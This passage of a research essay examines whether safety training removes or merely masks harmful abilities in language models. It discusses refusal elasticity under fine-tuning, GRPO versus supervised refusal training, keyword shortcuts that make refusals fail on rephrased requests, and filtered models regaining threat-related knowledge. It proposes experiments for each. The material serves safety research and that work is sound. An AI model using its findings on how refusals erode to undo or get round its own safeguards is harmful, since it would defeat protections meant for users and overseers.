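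Heavy fine-tuning destroyed some abilities in the toy networks, so the wrapper account may fit a model like Composer 2.5 less well than it fits DeepSeek-V3. But a long post-training stage need not include long safety training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model trained on 30 trillion tokens in pretraining and another 3.55 trillion in mid-training, followed by thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. The developers trained three specialist models, one for scientific reasoning, one for coding, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them. Training on science and code is unlikely to remove an unwanted ability, and may well strengthen the general skills behind it.

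Longer safety training might also make refusals last longer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises the "elasticity" account, in which models slip back quickly because the pretraining data far outweigh the safety data. Guo and colleagues' figures give this only mixed support. Increasing the extra safety examples from 256 to about 10,000 greatly reduced the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples in Llama, but only slightly in Qwen, and the models with 256 extra examples did worse than those with none.

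*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) holds total compute fixed while varying the share used for reinforcement learning from 20% to 80%. A proper test could apply the same design to counting networks, giving fine-tuning 0.2%, 5%, 50% or 85% of the steps at each of several learning rates. Probes and retraining would then show when the network loses the ability to compute the old count.

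### Rewards in place of examples

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach safety, as Microsoft AI did, but Jain and colleagues did not include it in their experiments. Guo and colleagues also left it out, covering only supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and they list this as a limitation.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO might disturb an old ability less, because a group of attempts that all earn the same reward has no effect on the weights. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and gets the same reward for every refusal. If it makes 16 attempts per group, 85% of the groups will contain only refusals, so training on them changes nothing. The model learns little from that request once it refuses reliably, which would leave the underlying ability mostly intact.

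Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it produces. If the model sometimes starts to comply halfway through a refusal, training can penalise that, while a fixed set of example answers may never contain such a case. Shang and colleagues' results give some reason to take this seriously. They had a model write its own answers to safety prompts while a teacher model, which had met safety material throughout its pretraining, corrected the probabilities token by token. After later training on mathematics, harmful answers rose by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 after ordinary safety training. The method used no reward, so it isn't reinforcement learning, and the researchers credit the teacher as well as the use of the model's own answers.

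Researchers could use the toy safety network to compare refusal taught by rewards with refusal taught by examples. They could train one copy each way, stop both at the same refusal rate, and check whether each copy still computes the forbidden mapping and how quickly it returns to it.

### Refusals in many forms

The toy safety network always refused with null tokens, whereas a chatbot's refusals vary in wording, may include an explanation and sometimes offer partial help. The single dominant direction among unsafe inputs is perhaps the toy finding least likely to carry over to large language models, because a network that produces different refusals needs more than one direction.

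The behaviour itself may depend less on this choice. When Rathi and Radford taught models to refuse medical questions, they got similar results whether the refusal was a sentence or a single token. In both cases, models that had never seen medical terms in pretraining learned to refuse better than normal models did.

Guo and colleagues found that refusals in large models are also unusually concentrated, though in a different sense. They measured how sensitive the probability of a correct response is to weight changes in different directions. Among the 64 most sensitive directions in each part of the network, the top one accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity for refusals and 27% for answers to science questions. But refusals, unlike science answers, tend to begin with the same few words, so the difference may have nothing to do with safety.

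Researchers could check this by training one copy of a large model to answer gardening questions with a single stock sentence and another copy to decline them in hundreds of different ways. If only the first copy showed the same concentration, the concentration would come from the wording. Running both versions in the toy network would show how much of that network's geometry depends on the null token.

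### Shortcuts nobody planted

The counting data deliberately included a shortcut that rewarded the network for continuing to count a's. Real safety data surely contain shortcuts too, but probably of another kind. If most harmful requests in the data mention weapons, a model can learn to refuse requests that contain such words. This would leave the underlying ability intact without using it, so the refusal would fail on harmful requests phrased differently, and researchers would find no equivalent of "count plus 1".

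Models can also appear to recover an ability when they are only using shortcuts in the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of their threat-related test, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Training filtered models on deliberately false biology still often raised their scores. False text shouldn't teach true facts, and the researchers suspect that the models had learned enough about the subject's general character to guess better. A similar effect could be mistaken for the return of a hidden ability in any study that relies on multiple-choice questions.

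Researchers could plant a shortcut in a large model much as Jain and colleagues did in a small one. For example, they could train models to decline cooking questions, with the word "please" in 0%, 50%, 80% or 100% of those questions and in none of the ordinary ones. Testing the models on cooking questions without "please" would show how much the refusal depends on that word. Retraining them would show whether a refusal based on the word disappears faster than one based on the topic.

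### Abilities without an exact definition

Jain and colleagues could define exactly what it means to count a's, and on which inputs. Nobody can define knowledge of virology or the ability to write a persuasive lie that precisely, so studies of large models have to use test scores.

Filtering the training data helps because researchers then know what a model mostly hasn't been trained on. But a model can learn from the small amounts that remain. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Filtered models can also use missing knowledge when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on threat-related questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. These models lacked the facts but had the skill to apply them, and the word "capability" can refer to either.

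Filtering out toxic text hasn't reliably produced models that resist retraining. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because toxicity is a tendency, which needs no precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small set of documents. A model trained on filtered text can therefore serve as a control for whether safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in place. But refusing is also a tendency, so there may be no such control for the willingness to share that knowledge.

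Researchers could avoid this problem by giving a large model an ability that has an exact definition. For example, they could invent a cipher with fixed rules and add worked examples to the pretraining data of one model but not of an otherwise identical one. They would train the first model to refuse to use the cipher, then teach the cipher to both models and compare how fast they learned. Because the right output is known for every input, researchers could also use probes to look for it inside the first model while that model refuses. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their 1-billion-parameter models on five GPUs, so a university laboratory could afford to try this.
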